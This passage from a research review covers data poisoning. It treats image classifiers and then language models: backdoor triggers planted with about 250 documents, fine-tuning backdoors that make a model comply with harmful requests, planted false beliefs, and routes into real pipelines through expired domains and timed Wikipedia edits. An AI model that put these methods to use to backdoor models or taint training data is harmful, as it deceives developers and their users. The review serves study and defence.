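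Their own attack uses the same derivative but avoids inverting the matrix by computing the product it needs iteratively. Each iteration takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. They also train a second network to turn clean pictures into poisons, so that thousands of poisons change together. This network takes one training step for every 20 the classifier takes. The poisons keep their correct labels. Finally, they train a new classifier from scratch on the clean pictures and the poisons.

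With poisons equal to 3% of the clean set, or an η of 2.9%, the small network's accuracy on MNIST fell by 1.11 points, from 99.13% to 98.02%. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 5.54 points, from 94.95% to 89.41%. Both networks made more than twice as many mistakes as before. Simply giving wrong labels to the same number of pictures lowered accuracy by 0.01 points on MNIST and 0.16 points on CIFAR-10.

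The attacker needs only a rough idea of the architecture. On MNIST, poisons designed on the convolutional network lowered the accuracy of a simpler, fully connected network by 1.47 points, almost the same as the 1.50 points from poisons designed on that network itself. Poisons designed on the fully connected network transferred less well, lowering the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.62 points, compared with 1.11 for poisons designed on the convolutional network. Poisons designed on logistic regression, a linear classifier, had little effect on either network.

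### Models that a small budget cannot reach

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked whether the small losses came from weak attacks or from a limit on what poisoning can do. They compared the poisoned MNIST network with one whose parameters they had overwritten directly. Overwriting the parameters with a relative change of 0.5 lowered accuracy by 24.78 points, while the 2022 poisons had changed them by 0.74 and lowered accuracy by 1.11 points. Much worse models therefore exist close to the clean one, but training on poisoned data may not produce them.

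To study this, the researchers choose a set of bad parameters $\theta_b$ first and then look for poisons that make training settle there. At that point, the gradients of the clean and poisoned examples have to balance:

$$(1-\eta)\,g_C(\theta_b)+\eta\,g_P(\theta_b)=0$$

Here $g_C$ and $g_P$ are the average gradients of the clean examples and the poisons. The budget matters because each poison's gradient can only be so large in some directions.

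For logistic regression with two classes, let $t$ be the confidence with which $\theta_b$ gives a poison its own label. The poison pulls the parameters towards larger values with a strength of $t/(1+e^t)$. If $t$ is close to zero, the pull is weak. If $t$ is large, the model already fits the poison and training almost ignores it. The strongest possible pull is about 0.28, at a $t$ of about 1.28. If the clean examples pull towards smaller values with a strength of $a=\langle\theta_b,g_C(\theta_b)\rangle$, the poisons can balance them only when

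$$\eta\;\ge\;\frac{a}{a+0.28}$$

Below this budget, no set of poisons makes training settle at $\theta_b$. If $a$ is negative, the clean examples pull in the opposite direction and there is no minimum budget.

The threshold applies to one set of parameters and does not limit the loss of accuracy. In an example from Lu and colleagues, three clean points lie on a line at −1, 0 and 1, with the middle one labelled negative and the others positive. Logistic regression gives every point a two-thirds chance of being positive. Doubling its parameters raises that to four fifths and requires an η of about 40%, but both models call all three points positive, so the attack changes none of the predictions. Halving the parameters also leaves the predictions unchanged, but an attacker can do this with any budget above zero by placing a poisoned point far enough away.

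For neural networks, exceeding the corresponding threshold is necessary but not sufficient, so an attack with a larger budget may still fail. The estimated threshold is 49% for the overwritten MNIST network and 56% for a ResNet-18 that has lost 21.69 points on CIFAR-10. These estimates use the two-class formula, which matched the experiments better. The formula the researchers proved for ten classes gives about 20% and 24%.

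An attacker can do a lot of harm without reaching $\theta_b$. The 2023 attack, Gradient Canceling, adjusts the poisons to bring the sum in the balance equation as close to zero as possible. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost.

| Network and data | Clean accuracy | 2022 attack, η 2.9% | Gradient Canceling, η 2.9% | Gradient Canceling, η 9.1% | Gradient Canceling, η 50% | Bad model it aims at |
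|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 99.13% | 1.11 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 24.78 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 5.54 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 21.69 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 4.42 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 24.77 |

At an η of 2.9%, far below any of the estimated thresholds, Gradient Canceling did 39% to 63% as much damage as the bad model. Halving the target parameters for the MNIST network left its predictions almost unchanged but made the parameters easier to reach, and the accuracy loss at this budget rose from 9.55 to 12.03 points.

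Part of this improvement depends on pixel values outside the range found in the clean data, which Gradient Canceling can produce but an ordinary image file usually can't store. Clipping the poisons to that range reduced the accuracy loss on MNIST from 9.55 to 5.87 points. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that the attack assumes the attacker knows a lot, including the network's architecture and the clean training data.

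### Weak attacks or resistant networks

Some evidence suggests that networks resist small amounts of untargeted poison. The attacks on support vector machines and the back-gradient attack both weakened as training sets grew. When Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled images as clean ones in the 2022 experiments, the two MNIST networks lost only about 0.1 points of accuracy. Even much stronger attacks need large amounts of poison to reproduce some bad models exactly.

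But attacks have become much stronger on the same networks and with the same budget. On the small MNIST network, with poisons equal to 3% of the clean data, the drop in accuracy grew from 0.09 points for the back-gradient attack to 1.11 in 2022 and 9.55 in 2023, or 5.87 after clipping. The early drops were therefore small mostly because the attacks were weak. Lu and colleagues conclude that existing attacks are under-optimized and say that their own could also improve.

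Nobody has shown how much accuracy a network like these can lose at a small η. The mathematical result that untargeted poison lowers accuracy by at most about 2η, or 5.8 points here, assumes enough training data for the set of rules that the learner considers. ResNet-18 is flexible enough to fit almost any labelling of 50,000 pictures, so the result does not apply to it, and its loss of 13.73 points is well above that bound. Both explanations may be partly right if networks lose little accuracy to crude poison but much more to carefully designed poison.

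### Altering nearly every training picture

Accuracy falls much further in research on "unlearnable examples", where the attacker is usually the owner of the data. Someone who wants to stop others from training a useful classifier on their photographs alters each one slightly before posting it online. One common method chooses pixel changes that make the training loss as low as possible. A network can then label the pictures from the added noise alone, so it learns little about what they show. New pictures don't contain the noise, and the network gets most of them wrong.

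Yu and Sakuma compared seven such methods on CIFAR-10. When they altered all the training pictures, accuracy fell from 94% to between 8% and 22%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. When they altered 80%, accuracy stayed between 86% and 94%. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in a test of one method. Accuracy was 94.38% with a fifth of the pictures altered, 86.85% with four fifths altered, and 19.93% with all of them altered.

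The remaining clean pictures make such a difference because the noise doesn't help the network fit them. At 80%, the developer still has 10,000 clean pictures, and the network has to learn from their contents. Altering every picture leaves none clean, which an attacker who adds poisons to a clean data set can never do, no matter how many they add. The 75-point loss here therefore reflects a different kind of attack from the one that lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 points. For an owner whose data make up only part of the training set, the results at 80% or below are the relevant ones.

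In Yu and Sakuma's method for this case, the owner first trains a deliberately bad network on some clean pictures and the owner's pictures with random wrong labels. The owner then alters the pixels of the correctly labelled pictures so that each training step moves an ordinary network towards the bad one. Like Gradient Canceling, this method avoids the conflict in the original problem by choosing a bad model in advance.

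| Share of CIFAR-10 training pictures altered | Accuracy, pixel changes up to 8 | Up to 16 | Up to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.5% | 92.7% | 88.4% |
| 40% | 92.3% | 91.1% | 72.0% |
| 60% | 91.3% | 83.9% | 64.1% |
| 80% | 90.9% | 78.0% | 60.2% |

The method causes large losses of accuracy only when at least 40% of the data is altered and pixel values change by up to 25 out of 255. Most of the experiments on single pictures use a limit of 8 or 16. Yu and Sakuma argue that 40% is reasonable for a data owner, since a developer who could find enough clean pictures to dilute the altered ones further might not need the owner's data. That argument does not apply to an outsider who wants to damage somebody else's classifier.

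The owner does not need to know which clean pictures the developer will use. With 40% of the data altered, accuracy fell to 71.5% when the owner had the exact pictures and to 72.0% when the owner substituted others from the same source. The method also worked against four network designs when the owner prepared the pictures on a small network of a different design, with accuracy ranging from 69% to 77% when 40% of the data was altered.

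### From one picture to all pictures

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) gives a rough comparison between the narrowest target and the widest, because the attacker can change the goal by putting a different loss into the same procedure. The procedure approximates the attacker's problem by simulating only two training steps ahead. It starts from 24 networks at different stages of training, averages the attacker's loss over them, and adjusts the poisons 60 times. It also restarts the networks from new random parameters along the way, so that the poisons don't depend on one particular training run.

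MetaPoison succeeded against a single picture 40–90% of the time at an η of 1%, depending on the network and the classes. For example, ResNet-20 classified a target bird as a dog 72% of the time. The poisons barely affected overall accuracy until η reached 10%.

When Lu and colleagues applied MetaPoison to all inputs, at an η of 2.9%, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 2.05 points. An attacker with nearly three times the budget thus caused about one additional mistake in every 49 pictures, though the comparison is loose because the networks and training settings differ. Lu and colleagues attribute the weak result to MetaPoison having been designed to attack chosen targets. Their own method lowered the same network's accuracy by 5.54 points at the same budget, so the choice of method does explain part of the gap. Even Gradient Canceling's 13.73-point drop is far from enough to make the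 network misclassify most pictures.

An attacker can also target a specific picture but accept any wrong label for it. Huang and colleagues tested a "self-concealment" attack of this kind, in which someone alters their own photographs so that a face-recognition system will later fail to identify them. In a simulation with birds and airplanes, at an η of 10%, the attack succeeded in 100% of trials with a bird and 95% with an airplane. In another test, the attacker chose both the picture and the wrong label but spread the same poison budget evenly over all ten classes, and succeeded 40–50% of the time. Spreading the poison could help when no single class has enough examples to poison.

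### Groups and classes as targets

An attack of intermediate breadth targets a group of pictures or a whole class, rather than one picture or all pictures. Jagielski and colleagues define the group in a subpopulation attack in one of two ways. The attacker can use recorded attributes, such as the age and ethnicity of people in face photographs, or have an algorithm cluster examples with similar features. The attacker then adds examples from the group with a wrong label, so they need enough such examples and a description of the group that will still fit the pictures the model later classifies.

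An attacker who targets a cluster doesn't have to choose the group in advance. They can compare many clusters and attack one that looks easy, much as a spammer can choose the easiest wording for an advertisement.

*Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Zhao and Lao, 2022) describes attacks that target entire classes. One attack makes the network classify new images of all kinds as one class that the attacker chose. Another makes it misclassify images of one class while the other classes keep their accuracy. In both cases, the attacker has to know that the developer's classifier will include the targeted class. To attack the class "otter", for instance, the attacker needs training pictures of otters but doesn't need to know which otters the classifier will see. The attack fails if the developer uses only a broader class, such as "mammal".

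A wider target generally takes more poison. Suppose a training set has 50,000 pictures in ten equal classes, and the attacker adds one mislabelled picture for every clean picture in the target group. A group of 500 pictures takes 500 poisons, or an η of about 1%. A whole class takes 5,000, or 9.1%, and all ten classes take 50,000, or 50%. An attacker who optimizes the poisons may need far fewer, but narrowing the group still saves poison. If the attacker defines the group too narrowly, however, it may not include the input they care about.

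### What held-out accuracy reveals

An attack that causes more wrong answers is also easier to detect. In a test set of 10,000 pictures, one extra mistake lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so nobody will notice the change even if the target picture is in the test set. A fall of five points means 500 extra mistakes, which a developer who knows the clean accuracy would almost certainly notice.

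Attacks of intermediate breadth make the network fail on a subpopulation or a whole class, and the drop in overall accuracy depends on the size of that group. If a subpopulation makes up 0.5% of the test set and the network gets all of it wrong, accuracy falls by at most half a point. Misclassifying all of one class lowers accuracy by up to ten points if there are ten equal classes, but by only 0.1 points if there are a thousand. Developers can easily find a failing class by checking the accuracy of each class separately. A failing subpopulation is harder to find because a data set can be divided into groups in a huge number of ways, and the developer has to test the right one.

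Huang and colleagues add that the victim of a targeted attack does not know which input to check. RONI missed most of the focused-attack emails in the spam-filter experiment for the same reason.

A small drop in overall accuracy may still look like ordinary variation. If a network is 95% accurate, its score on 10,000 randomly chosen test pictures has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points from sampling alone. Repeated runs of the attacks by Lu and colleagues varied by less than that, but every run used the same clean data, test set and training settings. A developer who updates the data, network and settings together could easily attribute a one-point loss to any of these changes.

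The developer may also have no clean result to compare with. Someone who trains ResNet-18 once on pictures collected from the internet and gets 89.41% accuracy can't know that the clean pictures alone would have given 94.95%. On harder tasks, even a large loss of accuracy can look normal. Gradient Canceling reduced ResNet-34's accuracy on TinyImageNet from 66.65% to 53.43%, and a developer who had never used that data set might accept the lower figure. Test pictures set aside from the downloaded data may be poisoned too. A network that relies on the noise in unlearnable examples could then do well on the test and fail only on new pictures.

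Defending against poisoning that the developer only suspects can lower accuracy more than the poisoning itself would. Lu and colleagues tested Deep Partition Aggregation, the voting defence from the mathematical results, on MNIST with an η of 0.8%. Gradient Canceling reduced the small network's accuracy by 2.77 points without the defence and by 1.66 points with 1,200 networks voting. But splitting the data among that many networks had already lowered clean accuracy from 99.13% to 95.53%.

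A developer who collects data from several sources can check for poison more directly by training a separate network on each source and comparing their accuracy. Yu and Sakuma tested this check against their own poisoning method and identified the poisoned source every time, because a network trained only on altered pictures did very badly. The check requires extra training and clean test pictures, and it works only if the poison lowers overall accuracy. If a source contained a few hundred pictures of Labradors altered to make a network mislabel one picture of an otter, a network trained on that source would probably be as accurate as the others.

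## Experiments on language models: triggers, topics and tasks as targets

The attacks on single pictures work because the attacker has the picture, or something close to it, before training. Someone who wants to mislead a chatbot's users rarely knows in advance what they will type. One user might ask whether a car is reliable, while another pastes in three brochures and asks for a comparison. Attackers therefore choose a broader target, such as a trigger phrase, a company's name, a topic or a kind of task.

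A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first pretrain it on a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, and then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of requests and answers, some of which show it refusing harmful requests. An attacker can try to poison either stage. In the experiments below, researchers put the poison directly into the training set, so the results don't measure how hard it would be for an attacker to get it there.

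### Looser targets

| What the attacker fixes before training | Which prompts are affected | What the attacker must still foresee |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger phrase and a behaviour | Any prompt that contains the phrase | That someone will put the phrase into a prompt |
| A named person, company or product, and a claim about it | Prompts about that subject, in any wording | That users will ask about it, and that the claim will still be useful |
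| A topic and a slant on it | Summaries, opinions and briefings that touch on the topic | That the topic will still matter when the model is in use |
| A task and some content to insert | Requests for that task, on any subject | That people will use the model for that task |

The first of these is a backdoor, and the other three are subpopulation attacks.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to make the target less specific. The attacker knows the format of a confidential record, such as a form with a card number, but not the number itself, and uses poisoned data to make the model memorize whatever number the victim's data contain.

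### The 250-document result

Earlier work on pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which can mean hundreds of millions of tokens for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attack's success depends on that share at all, or only on the number of poisoned documents.

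The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using a computing budget well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each set and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

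The planted behaviour was a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure it, the researchers had each model continue 300 test texts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$, perplexity is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, since the text was then noticeably degraded.

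The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500. In the successful attacks, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model in its standard run, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. In the smallest training set, of 6 billion tokens, that is an η of 0.007%. In the largest it is 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000. If the attack had needed the same share of every training set, the attacker would have had to place about 10,800 poisoned documents in the largest one.

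The researchers tried only three document counts, so they couldn't tell whether the threshold was exactly constant. It lay between 100 and 250 documents for every model, so it could have differed between models by a factor of up to 2.5. That is still small compared with a 43-fold difference in the amount of training text.

### Does the number depend on anything?

The coin example from the mathematical results suggests why the poisoned share of the training data might not matter. In that example, only honest tosses of the targeted coin counted against the poison. A trigger phrase that nobody else uses is like a coin with no honest tosses, because clean text never shows what should follow it. If this is the reason, the number of poisoned documents needed should stay constant only for targets that clean text rarely mentions. Souly and colleagues did not test this, because all their attacks used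 a trigger.

They did vary other conditions when they resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a halfway state that its developers had published. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. With η anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. But the attack needed more of them when they were concentrated in the same batches, the groups of examples processed in one training step. The researchers suspect that the attack requires a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. When they used batches that contained only poisoned examples, it took about four batches of 1,024 examples each. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour and one way of spreading the poisoned examples.

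They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that normally refuses harmful requests, to comply with them when a trigger was present. For a training set of $n$ examples, $k$ of them poisoned, they fitted the formula

$$\text{attack success rate}\approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could also fit the results. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, through OpenAI's commercial service, to switch to German. The attack's success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

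Most of the clean data added in the Llama tests had nothing to do with harmful requests. Every test used equal numbers of poisoned examples and examples of the model refusing a harmful request. The tests therefore show that adding unrelated data barely weakens the attack, but a developer who added thousands of refusals might well get a different result.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the developer's learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters. When the researchers raised it sixteenfold for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. An outsider can't know the learning rate in advance, but can prepare extra poisoned examples in case it is low.

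### Larger models, other behaviours and later training

The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper on attacks on AI agents, notes that the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to secretly leak private data. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents.

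It is also unclear whether such a backdoor survives later training. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the German backdoor weakened slowly. They then imitated safety training by fine-tuning the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This brought the attack success rate close to zero for Pythia, and 100 examples brought it below 30% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The test may overstate how well the defence works, because the researchers knew which behaviour to train against and a real developer wouldn't.

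Other evidence is mixed. According to Souly and colleagues, an earlier study by Zhang and co-workers found that backdoors planted in pretraining survived later training if they made the model output gibberish, but mostly did not if they unlocked harmful answers. Hubinger and co-workers found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they planted the backdoors after pretraining. Souly and colleagues report that their own pretraining attacks did not persist, and that they did not test realistic safety training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites them as having shown that such behaviour survives later training, which their paper doesn't support.

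### A task as the target

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that uses no trigger. The attacker chooses a task, such as writing a poem from a title, and tries to make the model include certain content in its answers, such as the name of a country. They added ten poisoned request-and-answer pairs to 1,000 clean ones, an η of about 1%, and fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model 500 new requests for the target task and 500 requests from 50 other tasks. The attack succeeds when an answer to the target task contains the chosen content, and spills over when an answer to another task contains it.

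For the poem task, the average attack success rate over all models and 16 versions of the poison was 38.8%. The most effective version for each model succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of the 12 models, and 91.5% of the time on the most vulnerable one. An attacker who can't test versions on the victim's model should expect a rate nearer the average, though some choices help fairly reliably. When the content was a fixed word or name, mentioning it five times in each poisoned answer instead of once raised the average from 26.0% to 57.7%.

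The attacker doesn't have to spell out everything the model should write. In one version, the poisoned poems contained seven different years. The fine-tuned models used 39 different years on average, and 82% of the years in their answers had not appeared in the poison. They had apparently learned to mention a year, without being limited to those seven. When the poems contained names of famous people instead, the models mostly repeated the two or three names from the poison.

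The other two target tasks, both story-writing tasks, were harder to poison, with average success rates of 22.0% and 12.3%. Requests for them also contained much more text, averaging 35 and 56 words, compared with three for a poem title. Sun and colleagues suggest that a longer request constrains the answer more. If so, an attacker has to foresee how much detail users will give as well as which task they will ask for.

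The planted content rarely appeared in answers to other tasks. The average rate was 0.47%, and the worst combination of model and poison reached 6.6%. Scores on three standard ability tests differed from the original models' scores by an average of one percentage point, so a developer who ran only such tests would probably miss the attack. Tasks similar to the target may be affected more, though, and an average over 50 varied tasks could hide this.

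The clean data contained no examples of the target task, so the ten poisoned pairs were the only poems in the set, which probably helped the attacker. A developer who wanted a model that writes poems would presumably include some clean ones, and the experiment does not show how many it would take to outweigh the poisoned pairs.

The other is the training method, which the developer chooses and the attacker has to guess. Most of the tests used LoRA, which uses less computation than full fine-tuning because it trains only a small set of added parameters. When Sun and colleagues adjusted all the parameters instead, the average success rate fell from 43.1% to 4.7%. They think that full fine-tuning spreads the poison's influence too thinly. But they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning, which may explain part of the drop, since Souly and colleagues found that lower learning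 rates require more poison.

Fine-tuning on narrow data can change a model's behavior broadly. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on old bird names gave GPT-4.1 a broad 19th-century persona, although the effect was much weaker in an open model. It also reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect, so a developer can't count on extra clean data to weaken it.

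### A belief about a named subject

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) is perhaps the most careful test of planted beliefs, because it compares each poisoned model with one given the same amount of truthful training. Tian and Rizoiu further trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on false statements about countries' capitals, 1,000 per country. In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital to the true one 95.8% to 100% of the time.

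They then tested whether the models would use the false fact in a task that the training data had never mentioned. In a guessing game, a fixed rule picked a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to yes-or-no questions about groups of cities. The rule picked the false capital in 2.7% to 21.3% of games, depending on the model, which was only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the truthfully trained models. Planting a wrong answer to an obvious question was easy, but the planted answer usually did not determine a decision that depended on it.

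The poison also did damage that the attacker had not specified. The share of games that ended with the true capital fell by 3.3 to 26.4 percentage points. In the worst case, Gemma-2-9B, the false capital accounted for only 10.3 of the 26.4 points. The rest came from the rule picking cities unrelated to the attack.

Tian and Rizoiu targeted a topic, the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, using Facebook posts that claimed police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people over the fires and charged 24 of them with lighting fires deliberately. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from the posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens, and asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

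The poisoned models made the false claim about arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers. Models trained on corrected posts made it in 3 of 36, and models trained on unrelated text in 1 of 36. Ten of the 12 prompts never mentioned arson, yet they produced 13 of the 15 false answers, so the poison worked on wordings that the posts' writers could not have foreseen. The models reproduced details less reliably, with only 7 of the 15 false answers giving the figure 183 and others giving 13, 18 or 133. The sample is small, and the three training runs varied widely, with 5, 2 and 8 false answers out of 12 each.

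Both experiments poisoned models after pretraining. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) instead trained models from scratch, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and an η between 0.001% and 0.1%. The poison favoured one of two competing companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. On 20 prompts kept out of training, the models clearly shifted towards the favoured company. Later fine-tuning on clean data removed much of the shift. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, but the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%.

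At the lowest η, the largest model read about 520,000 tokens of poison, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But Graf and colleagues held the share of poison fixed, so the largest model read 20 times as much poison as the smallest, and before fine-tuning the effect was about equally strong in both. If only the amount of poison mattered, the effect would probably be stronger in the larger model, unless the effect had already levelled off. The similar results fit the idea that poison about a well-known subject has to outweigh honest text about it, which grows with the training set. A direct test would hold the number of poisoned documents fixed for a famous company and for an invented one.

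Some beliefs are also easier to change than others, as with pictures. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports that the effect varied from fact to fact even under the same poisoning schedule.

### Lowering general ability

No published experiment appears to have lowered a language model's general ability with as few as about 250 documents. When Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5-9B on false capitals, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell 4.39 points, but nearly all of that drop came from the further training itself. A model trained on the true capitals lost almost as much, and the 0.31-point difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

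Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied the untargeted case directly. They pretrained models on text with random corruption and measured how much this raised perplexity on clean text. They say that they needed a larger share of poison than researchers who plant backdoors. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law,

$$\Delta\approx C\,\eta^{a}$$

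where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

In simple models, $a$ is 2, which makes small budgets nearly useless. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, the clean loss is $\theta^2/2$ and the loss on the poison is $(\theta-1)^2/2$. Training on the mixture minimizes

$$(1-\eta)\,\frac{\theta^2}{2}+\eta\,\frac{(\theta-1)^2}{2}$$

and settles at $\theta=\eta$, which raises the clean loss by only $\eta^2/2$. The loss curve is flat at its lowest point, so a small push hardly raises it. Halder and colleagues proved that this holds for any sufficiently smooth loss if training on clean data reaches such a minimum. Their real models did not follow this rule exactly. The measured values of $a$ were not whole numbers, which they explain by rare but informative examples in the data and by training that stops before it reaches the minimum.

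The rise in perplexity depends heavily on $a$. Suppose, for illustration, that poisoning 1% of the text raises perplexity by 10%. In the largest training set, 250 documents make up an η of 0.00016%. Poisoning that share would raise perplexity by 0.0016% if $a$ is 1, or by 0.13% if $a$ is 0.5. Nobody would notice either increase, but the same amount of poison was enough to plant the gibberish backdoor.

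An attacker who chose a common word as the trigger, to turn that backdoor into a general attack, would lose the advantage of an unused phrase. Clean text is full of common words followed by sensible sentences, and the poison would have to outweigh those examples.

The comparison may still understate the damage an untargeted attacker could do, because Halder and colleagues used random poison. Carefully designed poison did far more damage to image classifiers than crude poison at the same η, and the same might be true for language models. Testing this would take a lot of compute, since each trial in pretraining can require training another model from scratch.

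## Evidence from real data pipelines and reported incidents

In nearly all the experiments so far, the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves. An outsider has to rely on other people's systems to get it there. If the model is trained on web data, the poison must be online when the developer collects the data, get past the filters that remove unwanted pages, and still serve the attacker's purpose when people use the model. Meta released its language model Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 with a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, so anyone poisoning its pretraining data had to act at least seven months before the release. A firm bidding for a contract could rarely plan that far ahead.

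### Buying expired web domains

Many large image data sets are only lists of web addresses and captions, because distributing the pictures would raise problems of cost, privacy and copyright. Each developer downloads the pictures from the listed addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that the picture at an address can change after the list is published. When the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put new pictures at the old addresses, and developers who then download from those addresses get the new pictures paired with the old captions.

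The researchers examined ten such data sets. In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned pictures, 0.71% of the pictures were on expired domains. In PubFig, a list of celebrity photographs from 2010, the share was 6.48%. An attacker could control at least 0.01% of any of the ten for less than $60 a year, which for LAION-400M means about 40,000 pictures. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year it took to compile the list.

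Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of these data sets and logged the requests to find out whether anyone still downloaded the data. They returned only error messages, but they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

This method removes much of the uncertainty about access and timing. The attacker can see from the published list which addresses developers will visit, and doesn't need to know when they will visit if he keeps the domain. He still has to choose a target. In a simulation on their own copy of LAION-400M, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures whose captions suited the attack and whose domains were for sale, then trained a model that matches pictures with text. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label 60% of the time, with an η of 0.00025%. Attacks meant to make an image generator's safety filter block a chosen picture succeeded more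 than 90% of the time. Because the attacker can't edit the captions, the wrong label has to be one that already appears in the captions of enough pictures on domains that are for sale.

Six of the ten data sets now publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to the most popular download tool that checks the hashes and discards pictures that don't match. This stops the attack, but it also discards pictures that changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a data set from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who would lose more than half of the available pictures may well prefer to leave the check off. Three data sets released after the researchers first published their warning had no hashes.

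### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

An attacker who can change a page only briefly has to plan the timing much more carefully. Developers who train on Wikipedia normally use its official snapshots, which are copies of the whole encyclopedia made at regular intervals. Editors often remove a malicious edit within minutes, but if the article is copied before they do, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently.

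Carlini and colleagues found that the snapshot process visited articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so they could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. They also found that, over 18 months of edits, about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. From these figures, and without making any edits themselves, they estimated that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would get into a snapshot. The estimate ignores bans and edit limits, which would probably stop a large-scale attack, but it also assumes only one attempt per article.

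The attacker also has to guess which snapshot the developer will use. English Wikipedia makes snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, so an edit captured on the 1st but removed before the 20th will be missing from the second snapshot. An attacker who buys an expired domain doesn't have to make this guess.

Smaller Wikipedias are often easier to poison, mainly because they take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable. Of the 35 other languages studied, 22 were more exposed than English. The median share of successful edits was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

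The researchers recommended that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or wait before it finalizes a snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. By their figures, editors revert about 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, acknowledged the weakness. A delay would help least with articles that few editors watch, which an attacker with a single obscure target might need to edit.

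### How much planted text survives

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training set for language models. Most of the rest comes from crawls of ordinary websites, many of which let visitors post comments. Graf and colleagues, who trained models to favour one company over another, also estimated how often such a comment would end up in training data. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

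$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}\mid\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered}\mid\text{captured, injectable})$$

| Step | What the researchers did | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Injectable | Looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web crawls | 3.4% |
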